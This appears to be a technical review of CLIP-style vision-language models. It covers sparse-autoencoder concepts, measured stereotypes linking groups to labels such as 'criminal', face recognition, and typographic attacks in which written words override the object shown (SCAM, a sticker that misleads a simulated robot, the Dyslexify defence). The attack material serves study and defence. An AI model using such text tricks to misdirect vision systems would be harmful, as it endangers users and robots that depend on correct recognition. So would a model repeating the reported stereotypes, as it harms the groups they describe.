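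SAE training uses no words, so an SAE can find concepts nobody thought to list. To name a concept, researchers usually compare its direction with the text embeddings of a large vocabulary and take the closest word. The labels therefore depend on how well CLIP aligns images with text.

### Common concepts are stable and rare ones are not

*Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of SAEs on the shared space. The study used SAEs trained on 600,000 COCO embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, a vision-language model trained by prediction instead of contrast. The SAEs reconstructed the embeddings better than an older factorisation method that used the same number of concepts.

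The researchers then trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, each with 4,096 concepts and a different random start. To compare two of them, they paired up the concepts so that the directions matched as well as possible overall. For dictionaries with directions $d_i$ and $d'_i$, the stability is the average cosine of the best pairing $\pi$:

$$\text{Stability}=\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} d_i\cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

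Stability averaged only 0.16 across all 4,096 concepts, but it was 0.92 for the 512 that carried about 99% of the total activation. The other 3,584 must therefore have matched with an average cosine of at most about 0.05, so retraining the SAE practically replaced them.

The researchers also varied the training mix from five images per text to five texts per image. This shifted the balance between image and text concepts, but the most active concepts stayed much the same.

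Common concepts included "red" and "two women", while rare ones included "yaks" and "valentines day hearts". The rare concepts can be meaningful, but each reduces the reconstruction error so little that another training run may not learn the same ones. This is a problem for safety audits, which often look for rare things. If one SAE lacks a "grenade" concept, another run might produce it, and neither result is strong evidence of whether CLIP can recognise a grenade.

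### Why most concepts respond only to images or only to text

To measure whether a concept is used for images, texts or both, Papadimitriou and colleagues divide its average activation on images by the sum of its averages on images and texts:

$$\text{Modality}_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{txt}}[z_i]}$$

A score of 1 means the concept responds only to images, 0 means only to texts, and 0.5 means equally to both. In all four models, the scores clustered near 0 and 1, and concepts with those scores accounted for almost all of the activation.

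The researchers tested whether these concepts just record if the input is an image or a text by using each concept's direction to classify inputs as one or the other. Many of the most active concepts told the two apart almost perfectly, but a substantial number did little better than guessing, especially in CLIP and AIMv2.

The encoder's cutoff can make a concept one-sided, so that it activates for images but not texts or the reverse, even when its direction barely separates the two. Suppose photos of surfboards score about 0.32 on a concept and captions about surfboards score about 0.28. If the cutoff is 0.30, only the photos activate the concept.

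The researchers take these near-neutral directions as a sign of meaning shared by images and texts. Accuracy near 50% isn't enough to establish that, since Sharma and Saxena found that random directions can't tell images from texts either. The bridge score is a more demanding test. For an image concept $i$ and a text concept $j$, it is

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{img}}\,z_j^{\text{txt}}\big]\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

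where the average runs over matching image–caption pairs. The score is high only if the two concepts respond to the same pairs and also point in similar directions. A visual concept for surfboards, for example, was linked to a whole group of text concepts with related descriptions. CLIP can therefore match a photo to its caption even if the SAE represents them with entirely different concepts. An operator who suppresses only the text concept, however, would leave the image concept in place.

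### Recovering concepts that images and texts share

Several papers from 2026 try to give images and texts a common set of concepts. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, attribute the split between image and text concepts partly to the training objective, which rewards reconstruction without comparing an image's activations with its caption's. They prove that if a dictionary splits completely by modality, a larger one exists in which every matching pair shares some activation. A complete split is therefore avoidable, but the larger dictionary may need one extra direction for every training pair, so the shared concepts are not guaranteed to be general.

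Their method adds a penalty on the activations $z$ of an image and $u$ of its caption:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gs}}=\sum_i\sqrt{z_i^2+u_i^2}$$

The penalty is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, if the image and caption activate the same concept with strength 1, and 2 if each activates a different concept with that strength. Training also hides the same random concepts from both inputs, so both can use only the remaining concepts.

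Kaushik and colleagues measured how much image–text alignment survived by running zero-shot classification on the activations instead of the embeddings. On ImageNet, a standard TopK SAE scored 30.3%, their full method 37.3%, and the original CLIP embeddings 68.6%. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 65.7%, 84.2% and 91.6%, respectively.

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue that the split has a deeper cause. They trained one SAE on images and another on texts, then matched image concepts with text concepts that were active on the same image–caption pairs. Even the most strongly correlated concepts usually had different directions. For example, an image concept and a text concept for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine between their directions was 0.58. Correlated concepts may not mean the same thing, since dogs and leashes also appear together.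 But Schrodi and colleagues found a similar mismatch with labelled properties such as "green", so imperfect pairing is unlikely to explain the whole mismatch.

If the two directions have cosine $\rho$, the best single direction to replace them lies halfway between them and loses a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$ of the concept's squared strength in each modality. For the baseball concepts, $\rho = 0.58$, so the loss is 21%. An SAE with enough capacity therefore reduces its error by keeping the two directions separate.

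Lee and colleagues therefore keep the two SAEs separate, then renumber the text concepts so that each has the same number as the image concept it correlates with best. The table compares this method with others on CLIP, using the activations for retrieval and classification. Iso-Energy is another penalty that encourages shared activations.

| Method | Reconstruction error, COCO | Right caption ranked first, COCO (%) | Right image ranked first, COCO (%) | ImageNet, zero-shot (%) |
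|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| Shared SAE with Iso-Energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| Shared SAE with group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

Matching afterwards more than doubles retrieval accuracy without increasing reconstruction error, although the group-sparse penalty is slightly better on ImageNet. One-to-one matching also can't link a single concept, such as surfboard, to several kinds of description. *SAVERA* (2026), a November preprint, uses a shared encoder but separate decoders for vision and text.

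### Matryoshka autoencoders

The number of concepts $K$ is a compromise between a short list and an accurate one. Zaigrajew and colleagues avoid choosing a single value by training with many at once, an approach named after Russian nesting dolls. For each embedding, their Matryoshka SAE makes several reconstructions $\hat x_i$, using the top $k_i$ concepts for increasing powers of two, and adds up the errors:

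$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i\alpha_i\lVert x-\hat x_i\rVert^2$$

The top four concepts are always among the top eight, so the strongest ones have to give a rough reconstruction on their own, and the others add detail. The weights $\alpha_i$ set how much each level counts.

An SAE can reconstruct CLIP's embeddings without losing much information. On ImageNet pictures, a TopK SAE with 64 concepts left 17.2% of the variance in the embeddings unexplained, one with 256 left 1.1%, and the Matryoshka version that favours short lists left 0.7%. A linear classifier gave the original and reconstructed embeddings the same label 93.0% of the time with the 64-concept SAE and 98.7% with either of the others.

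The drawback is a longer list of concepts for each image. About 83% of the Matryoshka SAE's activations were zero, and since the dictionary had at least 4,096 concepts, roughly 700 or more were active for a typical image. That is too many to read, so a person would look at only the strongest few, which give a much rougher description. Zaigrajew and colleagues verified names for just over 120 concepts.

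*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a different design, which nests the dictionary itself so that its first part must reconstruct the input without the rest. This addresses a fault the paper demonstrates on artificial data, where an ordinary SAE's broad concepts did not activate whenever a narrower one was active. In CLIP, the equivalent would be a "weapon" concept that doesn't activate for rifles because "rifle" already covers them.

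Neither kind of nesting is designed to bring images and texts back together. In Kaushik and colleagues' comparison, the activations of a Matryoshka SAE scored 18.5% on ImageNet, lower than those of the standard TopK SAE.

### Sparse CLIP builds the concepts into training

Qin and colleagues trained a CLIP model whose own embeddings are sparse, so it needs no separate SAE. They modified ordinary contrastive training by adding a ReLU after each encoder's last layer, which removes negative values, and by expanding the embedding from 768 numbers to 55,296.

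These changes also explain why images and texts share concepts. When no entry is negative, the inner product of an image and a text is a sum of products that are zero or positive, so it can be high only if the same entries are active in both, and near zero only if the active entries barely overlap. Contrastive training raises this score for matching pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones, which favors shared concepts. Most of the resulting features responded to both images and texts, and this was already true after 1% of training.

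They trained two sparse models on 2.2 billion image–text pairs, capping the multiplier $s$ at 50 for one and 40 for the other, and compared them with an ordinary model of the same type. The accuracy figures are percentages.

| | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse, cap 50 | Sparse, cap 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active entries | 100 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Average of six general datasets | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| ImageNet alone | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
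| Average of six fine-grained datasets | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| COCO, right image ranked first | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| COCO, right caption ranked first | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

Sparsity barely reduced average classification accuracy, but it did reduce retrieval accuracy. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models concentrate on the main subject of a picture, while COCO captions often mention several. The larger final layer adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, so they can't tell whether the gains come from sparsity or from size.

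Each feature was named by finding which of 98,619 words activated it most. One feature responded to David Beckham. Another responded to British currency, buildings and food, and its top words were mostly city names. Names can go out of date during training, because what a feature responds to can change. The Beckham feature had earlier responded to goatees and then to Ryan Gosling.

For the steering test, they connected the sparser model to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct language model and asked the combined model to name the main subject of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They used the text encoder to find the features most active for the correct label and set them to zero, then raised the top features of a randomly chosen label to a fixed strength. The answers moved away from the correct label and towards the new one. With strong settings and many edited features, the model more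 often gave abnormally long, broken answers. A strength of 2.0 on one or two features worked best. The names are therefore useful for control, at least for ImageNet's object classes.

Sparse CLIP can't be used to audit an existing model, because it is a new model with its own concepts. Researchers still need an SAE or a method like SpLiCE to audit the encoders now used in commercial products.

### Do the names describe what the concepts do?

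A name can fit the images that activate a concept but poorly predict the effect of changing that concept. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) measured both the fit and the effect for an SAE with 65,536 concepts, trained on layer 22 of a CLIP image encoder, before the final embedding. A labelling tool called CLIP-Dissect named each concept and scored how well the name fitted. The researchers then gave the chat model LLaVA a blank white image, switched on one concept at a time, and checked whether LLaVA's one-word answer resembled the name.

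Only 18.8% of the concepts scored above average on both tests. The averages are arbitrary cutoffs, so this isn't the share of concepts that work in any absolute sense. Of all the concepts, 38.7% scored above average on how well their names fit and 43.9% on steering, so if the two scores were unrelated, about 17.0% would be above average on both. The actual figure is barely higher, so how well a concept's name fits is a poor guide to whether the concept will steer the model as expected.

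Many words had no matching concept. The SAE's labels covered 96% of a list of 1,197 basic visual concepts, but only 55% of a list of 7,827 concepts related to ImageNet, on which the SAE was trained. Some of the missing words may have close synonyms among the labels. Kulkarni and colleagues address the gaps by deleting the least useful concepts and training new ones for the words a user asks for.

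SpLiCE's concepts are words from the start, so they don't need naming, but their weights need testing too. Bhalla and colleagues removed the weight on "glasses" and "eyewear" from the decompositions of face photos. Zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%. In this case, the two concepts carried much of the information about glasses and little about gender.

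### Comparisons with simpler methods

Almost any large dictionary can reconstruct embeddings to some extent, so a good fit alone doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced their 15,000 words with 15,000 random directions, the reconstructions were often about as close to the original embeddings as those built from words. But the word-based reconstructions did far better at zero-shot classification, coming close to CLIP's own accuracy. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that SpLiCE keeps the meaning and loses only noise. That conclusion may go too far, because zero-shot classification tests only what class names can pick out, and Radford and colleagues found that CLIP's image embeddings contain much more.

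A concept's coherence also has to be compared with a baseline. Qin and colleagues used the original CLIP encoder to measure how similar the images that activate the same feature are to one another. On ImageNet, two publicly available SAEs scored about 0.52 and the sparser Sparse CLIP model scored 0.56, but the baseline for the whole dataset was already 0.485. Qin and colleagues counted even very weak activations, which probably pulls the scores towards the baseline.

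To answer a specific question, such as whether a photo shows a weapon, an operator can instead train a linear probe on labelled examples. Qin and colleagues cite a study of language models in which probes on SAE activations had no consistent advantage over probes on the original activations. An operator who knows what to look for may therefore do as well without an SAE. The SAE's advantage is that it can find concepts nobody thought to label. An operator using it for this should retrain it several times and check which concepts reappear.

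## What associations about people has CLIP learned?

CLIP associates men with crime, women with their looks, and some ethnic groups with crime or terrorism. It learned these associations from web captions, and how strong they appear depends on the model, the training data and the test.

### How captions become distances

Contrastive training rewards anything that helps to match pictures with captions, including stereotypes. With unlimited capacity, the encoders would reach the lowest loss when

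$$s\,x\cdot y=\log\frac{p(\text{image},\text{text})}{p(\text{image})\,p(\text{text})}+\text{constant}$$

The fraction measures how much more often an image and a text occur together than they would by chance. Suppose captions with the word "criminal" accompany pictures of men twice as often as they would by chance. At a multiplier of $s=100$, minimising the loss then tends to raise the cosine by $(\log 2)/100$, or about 0.007. In the softmax, this small difference doubles the odds of "criminal" relative to a label with no such link.

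Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, trained classifiers to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of almost 200 million people in that dataset. Among people in pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, the share of men was 57% higher than in the dataset as a whole. The share who looked Black was 51% higher, the share who looked Middle Eastern was about three times as high, and the share who looked White was 22% lower.

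A caption describes the whole picture, not one person's role in it. If it mentions a murder, the person shown could be the suspect, the victim or the judge, but training links the word "murder" to that person's appearance in every case.

### Measuring an association

In a label test, the model chooses among descriptions such as "a photo of a criminal", and researchers compare how often each group receives each label. In a retrieval test, they search for a neutral phrase such as "a photo of a doctor" and count how many people from each group appear in the top results. A common measure, MaxSkew@K, divides each group's share of the first K results by its expected share and takes the logarithm of the largest ratio. If men make up half of a collection but 65% of the results, the score is log(0.65/0.50), or 0.26.

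An association test uses the embeddings directly. For a word $c$, a set $F$ of pictures of women and a set $M$ of pictures of men, Girrbach and colleagues compute

$$d(c)=\frac{\mu_F-\mu_M}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu_F$ and $\mu_M$ are the word's average cosines with the pictures in each set, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its cosines with all the pictures.

Suppose two pictures of women have cosines of 0.24 and 0.22 with "nurse", and two pictures of men have cosines of 0.20 and 0.18. The means are 0.23 and 0.19, and the standard deviation of all four values is 0.022, so $d$ is 0.04/0.022, or about 1.8. Dividing by the standard deviation makes words comparable, but $d$ would be the same if all the differences between the cosines were ten times smaller, even though the effect on a label would be much weaker.

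Girrbach and colleagues calculated $d$ for 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", in a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, and compared it with how often captions containing each word accompanied pictures of women. A linear fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation between words, depending on which photos they used for $F$ and $M$. This is good evidence that gender associations follow the captions, but the comparison would miss a bias that affected every word equally. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't White.

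*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 131 CLIP models link groups with pleasant or unpleasant things. It used the same measure but replaced each cosine with an item's average similarity to pleasant items minus its average similarity to unpleasant ones. Groups and attributes can each be images or texts, so each test has four versions.

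The versions give different results. On average, the models linked young people with pleasantness when the test used only text, but linked older people with it when the test used only images. When the models compared photos of people with pleasant and unpleasant words, the average result for race was the opposite of the usual human bias. An auditor who tests only text could therefore be wrong about the direction of a bias in images. *From Global to Local* (2025) also reports that the bias measured in CLIP depends on the data used to measure it.

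### What OpenAI found in 2021

Some of the multimodal neurons that Goh and colleagues found carried harmful associations. OpenAI described a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and an "immigration" neuron that responded to Latin America. Another neuron fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI thought such associations would probably remain after fine-tuning. However, a neuron's responses don't show how often the model mislabels people, which has to be tested separately.

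In *Evaluating CLIP*, OpenAI's own audit, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had the model label 10,000 face photos. It could choose from fourteen combinations of race and gender, four non-human labels such as "gorilla", and three crime-related labels. CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9% of all photos and to 14.4% of photos of Black people, the highest rate for any group. It gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of photos of men and 9.8% of photos of women. It gave these labels most often to photos of White people (24.9%) and Indian people (24.4%), compared with 16.4% for Black people.

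The results depended heavily on which labels were available. Adding the label "child" cut the share of people aged 10 to 19 given a crime-related or non-human label from 29.5% to 14.7%.

The labels CLIP assigned also depended on the probability threshold. When Agarwal and colleagues tested photos of members of Congress and kept only labels with a probability of at least 4%, the top labels for both genders included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At a threshold of 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

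### Larger datasets and larger models

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) repeated the label test on OpenCLIP models trained on either 400 million or 2 billion LAION pairs. They used photos of 597 people with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts, and replaced the race and gender labels with "human being". The table shows the percentage of each group that two of the models labelled "criminal".

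| Group | ViT-B/16, 400M | ViT-B/16, 2B | ViT-L/14, 400M | ViT-L/14, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89.0 | 49.5 | 12.4 | 77.4 |
| Latino men | 84.1 | 38.5 | 1.9 | 71.2 |
| White men | 62.6 | 26.9 | 8.1 | 61.3 |
| Asian men | 41.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 28.8 |
| Black women | 43.8 | 32.7 | 21.2 | 41.3 |
| Latina women | 20.5 | 14.3 | 3.6 | 39.3 |
| White women | 12.8 | 21.1 | 2.2 | 23.3 |
| Asian women | 7.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

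With more data, the larger model chose "criminal" far more often, while the smaller one chose it less often for every group except White women. For Black, Latino and White men, though, the increase mostly replaced another harmful label, "suspicious person", which fell by about as much. The change for women was worse than the table suggests. For White women, "human being" fell by 56 percentage points, while "criminal" rose by 21 and "suspicious person" by 34.

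Birhane and colleagues warn that different labels or wording could easily reverse these results. The two datasets differ in filtering as well as size. LAION's curators discarded pairs with a CLIP similarity score below 0.30 for the smaller dataset and below 0.28 for the larger one. According to the Mozilla Foundation, an earlier audit led by Birhane found that hateful and stereotyping text was nearly 12% more common in the larger dataset.

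Studies of other models find no consistent effect of size. In Ghate and colleagues' comparison, the choice of dataset predicted the strength of the associations, but the number of parameters and the amount of training data did not. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) found that a larger encoder reduced gender skew in OpenAI's CLIP but increased both gender and racial skew in OpenCLIP. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained on more data reproduce subtler human biases in judging people from their faces alone.

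### Filtered data and newer encoders

Developers often filter training data to raise accuracy, and this may strengthen associations. Ghate and colleagues found the largest effects in models trained on DFN, a dataset selected by a neural network. Compared with models trained on CC12M, the effect size $d$ was 0.61 higher for DFN models and 0.33 higher for LAION models.

However, that figure combines tests of race, gender and age with tests of whether flowers seem more pleasant than insects, and musical instruments more pleasant than weapons. Models that performed better on other tasks generally associated flowers and instruments more strongly with pleasantness, so part of DFN's 0.61 may reflect better recognition rather than more prejudice.

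DFN does well on a different test. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), a July preprint, compared 194 models, including SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. The models had to decide whether celebrities had blond hair. Each model's score was its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of gender and hair colour it did worst on, usually blond men. Models trained on the larger DFN dataset had the highest average score, 86.2%. This doesn't contradict Ghate and colleagues' result, because a model could recognise blond men reliably and still associate men with crime.

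Larger models tended to do better on the hair test, but they often also had more training data. When Sarridis and colleagues varied only the model's size, the larger model did worse in 16 of 26 comparisons and scored an average of 0.6 points lower across all 26.

Labeling human faces as non-human, a harm found in 2021, almost disappeared in models trained on newer filtered data. *DataComp* (2023) reports that its best models made this error at most 0.1% of the time in any group. But a model trained on its filtered data still misclassified 20.7% of Black men as women.

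Training in many languages doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) audited four multilingual models, including SigLIP 2, and rejected the idea that multilingual training reduces bias. In the three older models, skew was strongest in Hindi and Xhosa, which had the fewest training captions.

### Recognising named people

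CLIP can also link an individual face to a name. Agarwal and colleagues tested four CLIP models on photos of celebrities, giving them a list of possible names. The most accurate model picked the right name 59.2% of the time from 100 names, 43.3% from 1,000 and 42.2% from 2,000. Guessing would give 1%, 0.1% and 0.05%. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 names barely lowered accuracy, which suggests that CLIP had learned some faces well and others hardly at all.

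The test was easier than identifying a stranger in the street, because the right name was always on the list and the people had many photos online. Agarwal and colleagues expected more capable models to need fewer photos per person, which would extend the risk to people who aren't famous.

A model can learn a celebrity's face from hundreds of photos and recognise it in a new one without storing any of the originals, so recognition alone doesn't show that CLIP has memorised particular training pictures. A memorisation test would compare models trained with and without a given person's pictures, or check whether a model reveals details found in only one training pair. The celebrity test does neither, so it can't show how much CLIP retains about someone who appears in its data once or twice.

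Hiding faces removes only some of the information about people. DataComp blurred the faces in its training images, but models trained on those images could still classify race and gender well above chance. This result doesn't show whether blurring prevents models from learning names.

### Do debiasing methods hold up?

**Projecting out a direction.** Researchers can use the same projection they apply to the modality gap to remove a direction $v$ that separates pictures of men from pictures of women. *Fair PCA* extends this by removing differences between groups while keeping as much other variation as possible. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023) found Fair PCA the most effective of several methods on two image collections, FairFace and Flickr30K.

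It may not hold for text. Removing $v$ from the image embeddings removes it from every image–text score, but doesn't change comparisons between two texts or the output of an image generator that uses only the text encoder. A direction found in text may also miss much of the difference between images. If its cosine with the image direction were about 0.42, as Schrodi and colleagues found for properties such as "green", removing it would leave $1-0.42^2$, or 82%, of the squared length of the image direction.

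Developers can instead edit the text embeddings, as Bias Prompts does by projecting out unwanted directions. *Data Matters Most* reports that Bias Prompts was the best method for reducing gender skew in smaller versions of OpenAI's CLIP, but that two other methods reduced racial skew in OpenCLIP more reliably. None of the methods removed the bias completely.

**Ablating heads or features.** A simple version, CLIP-clip, deletes the embedding coordinates that correlate most with gender. In *Balancing the Picture* (2023), this lowered MaxSkew@25 on COCO photos from 0.27 to 0.23. For a balanced collection, that is roughly equivalent to cutting the larger group's share of the results from 65% to 63%. ImageNet accuracy also fell, from 63.2% to 60.1%.

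The method also did best on two other versions of the photos, but all three versions came from COCO, and the test measured image search, not associations between texts. The paper also suggests that much of the measured bias may come from backgrounds that tend to appear with one gender. Ablating whole attention heads helped CLIP ignore the background in photos of birds, but that experiment doesn't show whether removing a "gender" head would reduce stereotypes about people.

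**Rebalancing the data.** Girrbach and colleagues' results suggest that changing which people appear with which words in the training data would change the associations, but they leave that experiment to future work. Ghate and colleagues note that CC12M replaces people's names with the word "person", and models trained on it had some of the weakest associations. But CC12M is also far smaller than most of the other datasets, and their estimate combines image and text tests, so it doesn't show that replacing names weakened the associations in either kind of test.

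Fine-tuning on more suitable data has had mixed results. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on a medical dataset. Diagnostic performance improved across race, gender and ethnicity, but two measures of the gap between groups didn't reliably improve. Results also varied considerably between runs. BLIP-2 showed a similar pattern with the fine-tuned image encoder. These tests used only the image encoder, so they don't show whether fine-tuning changed the associations in text.

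## Why can a written word override the object in the picture?

CLIP's training rewards it for reading text in images, so a written word can affect its classification more than the object next to it. In 2021, Goh and colleagues stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. OpenAI called this a typographic attack and noted that it requires only a pen and paper.

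Web pictures often contain text, on packaging, book covers and posters or in watermarks, and their captions often repeat it, so reading the text helps CLIP match pictures to captions. Suppose a picture that shows the word "iPod" is 1,000 times as likely as chance to have "iPod" in its caption. If CLIP multiplies the cosine between picture and caption by 100, minimising the loss tends to raise that cosine by (log 1000)/100, or about 0.07, which is enough to overcome a lead of 0.05 for the right label.

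OpenAI also found a multimodal neuron for finance, which responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Writing "$$$" over a photo of a dog activated this neuron and made CLIP label the dog a piggy bank.

### The SCAM benchmark

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the problem with 1,162 photos that nine people took on their phones. Each photo shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words, including some that matter for driving, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn".

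Every photo comes in three versions: the original, one with the writing covered in the note's own colour, and one with the same word put back in a computer font. Because the scene stays the same, any change in accuracy comes from the word. The model chooses between two labels, the object and the written word, by comparing each label's cosine similarity to the image.

Across 99 CLIP-style models, handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. Westerhoff and colleagues report in the 2026 journal version that words in a computer font lowered it by 36 points. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the models.

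| Model | Training data | Word covered | Handwritten word | Computer font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1 | 40.1 | 26.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | CommonPool | 99.5 | 74.7 | 68.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7 | 69.2 | 52.3 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 99.4 | 70.9 | 58.9 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |

OpenAI's ViT-L/14 chose the written word over the object in most of the photos. This result is for a classifier whose labels include the written word. If "taxi" isn't among the labels, a note reading "taxi" can still change the scores, but the classifier can't answer "taxi". Westerhoff and colleagues also found that larger notes disrupted classification more.

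The two ViT-L/14 models have the same architecture, so the difference between them probably comes from how they were trained. A comparison of ViT-B/16 models from the OpenCLIP team points to data filtering. A model trained on an unfiltered web pool scored 88.7% on the handwritten notes. Filtering the pool by CLIP similarity score reduced this to 71.2%, while filtering by caption text alone raised it to 91.8%. A likely explanation is that CLIP gives high scores to pictures that display their own captions, so filtering by score keeps more of them. LAION's curators used such a filter. But filtering by score also improves training in other ways, and the model may read better simply because it is better trained.

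### A sticker in a robot's map

A wrong label can also lead to a wrong action. Iranmanesh and Liu tested this in *Not What You Asked For*, a May 2026 preprint, with a simulated household robot that has to find an object, pick it up and take it somewhere else. They put a sticker with the object's name near the robot's expected path, closer to the robot's starting point than the real object was.

The robot's own object detector isn't vulnerable to written words, so Iranmanesh and Liu added a frozen CLIP model to represent robots that rely on CLIP. The model scores how well a crop of each detected item matches the name of the requested object. If the highest score exceeds 0.28, the program labels that item as the target on a 3D map, and the label stays there after the item is out of view.

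Without stickers, the correct object scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25. A sticker with the correct object's name scores in the same range as the real object, so raising the threshold would reject both.

Without an attack, the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 tasks and reached the final placement step in another 49, so Iranmanesh and Liu tested the attack on these 59. The robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of them (68%) and delivered the wrong object to the destination in seven.

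In 37 of the 40 cases, the wrong object was the sticker itself, and in the other three it was a knife in front of the sticker. The simulator lets the robot grasp anything close enough without modelling contact, whereas a real gripper might fail to lift a flat sticker. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a single misreading can persist in a robot's memory than that robots will often deliver the wrong object.

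Iranmanesh and Liu suggest three safeguards but don't test them. The robot could confirm a label from several angles before storing it, check it again just before grasping, or treat any crop that contains printed text as unreliable. The first two may not help much against the sticker, because it can be legible from several angles and was still in view when the robot grasped the object. Checking for text addresses the cause more directly.

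### How the word reaches the image embedding

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced written words through the image encoders of five OpenCLIP models. They printed the name of a wrong class at a random place on each picture in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to predict the object and the other to predict the printed word.

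The object probe improved gradually across the layers. The word probe did badly in the early layers, but its accuracy rose sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the last layer in every model. Accuracy generally rose after attention layers and fell after MLP layers. This fits the architecture, because only attention can move information from the patches to the class token.

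To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photos that contained little text of their own. They then measured how much of each head's attention went to the text. If $\alpha_i^{l,h}(k)$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to patch $i$ of image $k$ when it updates the class token, the typographic attention score is

$$T^{l,h}=\sum_k\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{text}}\alpha_i^{l,h}(k)}{\sum_{i\in\text{all patches}}\alpha_i^{l,h}(k)}$$

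Suppose a head gives 0.30 of its attention to the class token, 0.49 to the text and 0.21 to the rest of the picture. That image adds 0.49/(0.49 + 0.21), or 0.70, to the head's score. In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network. The word probe's accuracy began to climb quickly only after the layers that contained these heads.

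A head can attend to text without passing on information about it, so the researchers also changed the heads' attention. They set the attention weight on the class token to a chosen value between 0 and 1 and rescaled the patch weights so that the total stayed at 1. The attack became more effective when attention shifted towards the patches and less effective when it shifted away. This is direct evidence that these heads carry information about the word to the class token.

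The highest-scoring head in ViT-B seems to do something similar by itself. It attended more to the patches when a picture contained text and more to the class token otherwise. It also attended more to the patches in some ordinary ImageNet pictures, which turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags.

### Removing the text-reading heads

Earlier defences all required training. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP and blended the new weights with the old ones, while Materzyńska and colleagues learned a projection to separate written from visual information. Defense-Prefix, from 2023, learns a token that goes before each class name in the text encoder. It leaves the image encoder unchanged, so it can't help a system that uses only that encoder. Another approach, from 2025, suppresses features found with a sparse autoencoder.

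Dyslexify needs labelled pictures but no training. It chooses the heads to remove as follows:

1. Rank all heads by their typographic attention score.
2. Take the next head on the list and set its contribution to the class token to zero, along with those of the heads already chosen.
3. If accuracy on pictures with added words doesn't improve, put the head back and try the next one. Stop after ten failures in a row.
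4. If accuracy on clean pictures is now at least one point below the original model's, put the head back and stop.
5. Otherwise, keep the head removed and return to step 2.

The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet-100. It includes a simpler defence that Hufe and colleagues also tested, which uses a text detector to find the words and blurs them before CLIP processes the picture.

| Model | Heads removed | Added words, no defence | Added words, Dyslexify | Added words, blurring | Clean, no defence | Clean, Dyslexify |
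|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 | 79.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| ViT-G | 29 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 83.2 | 82.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 85.1 | 84.7 |

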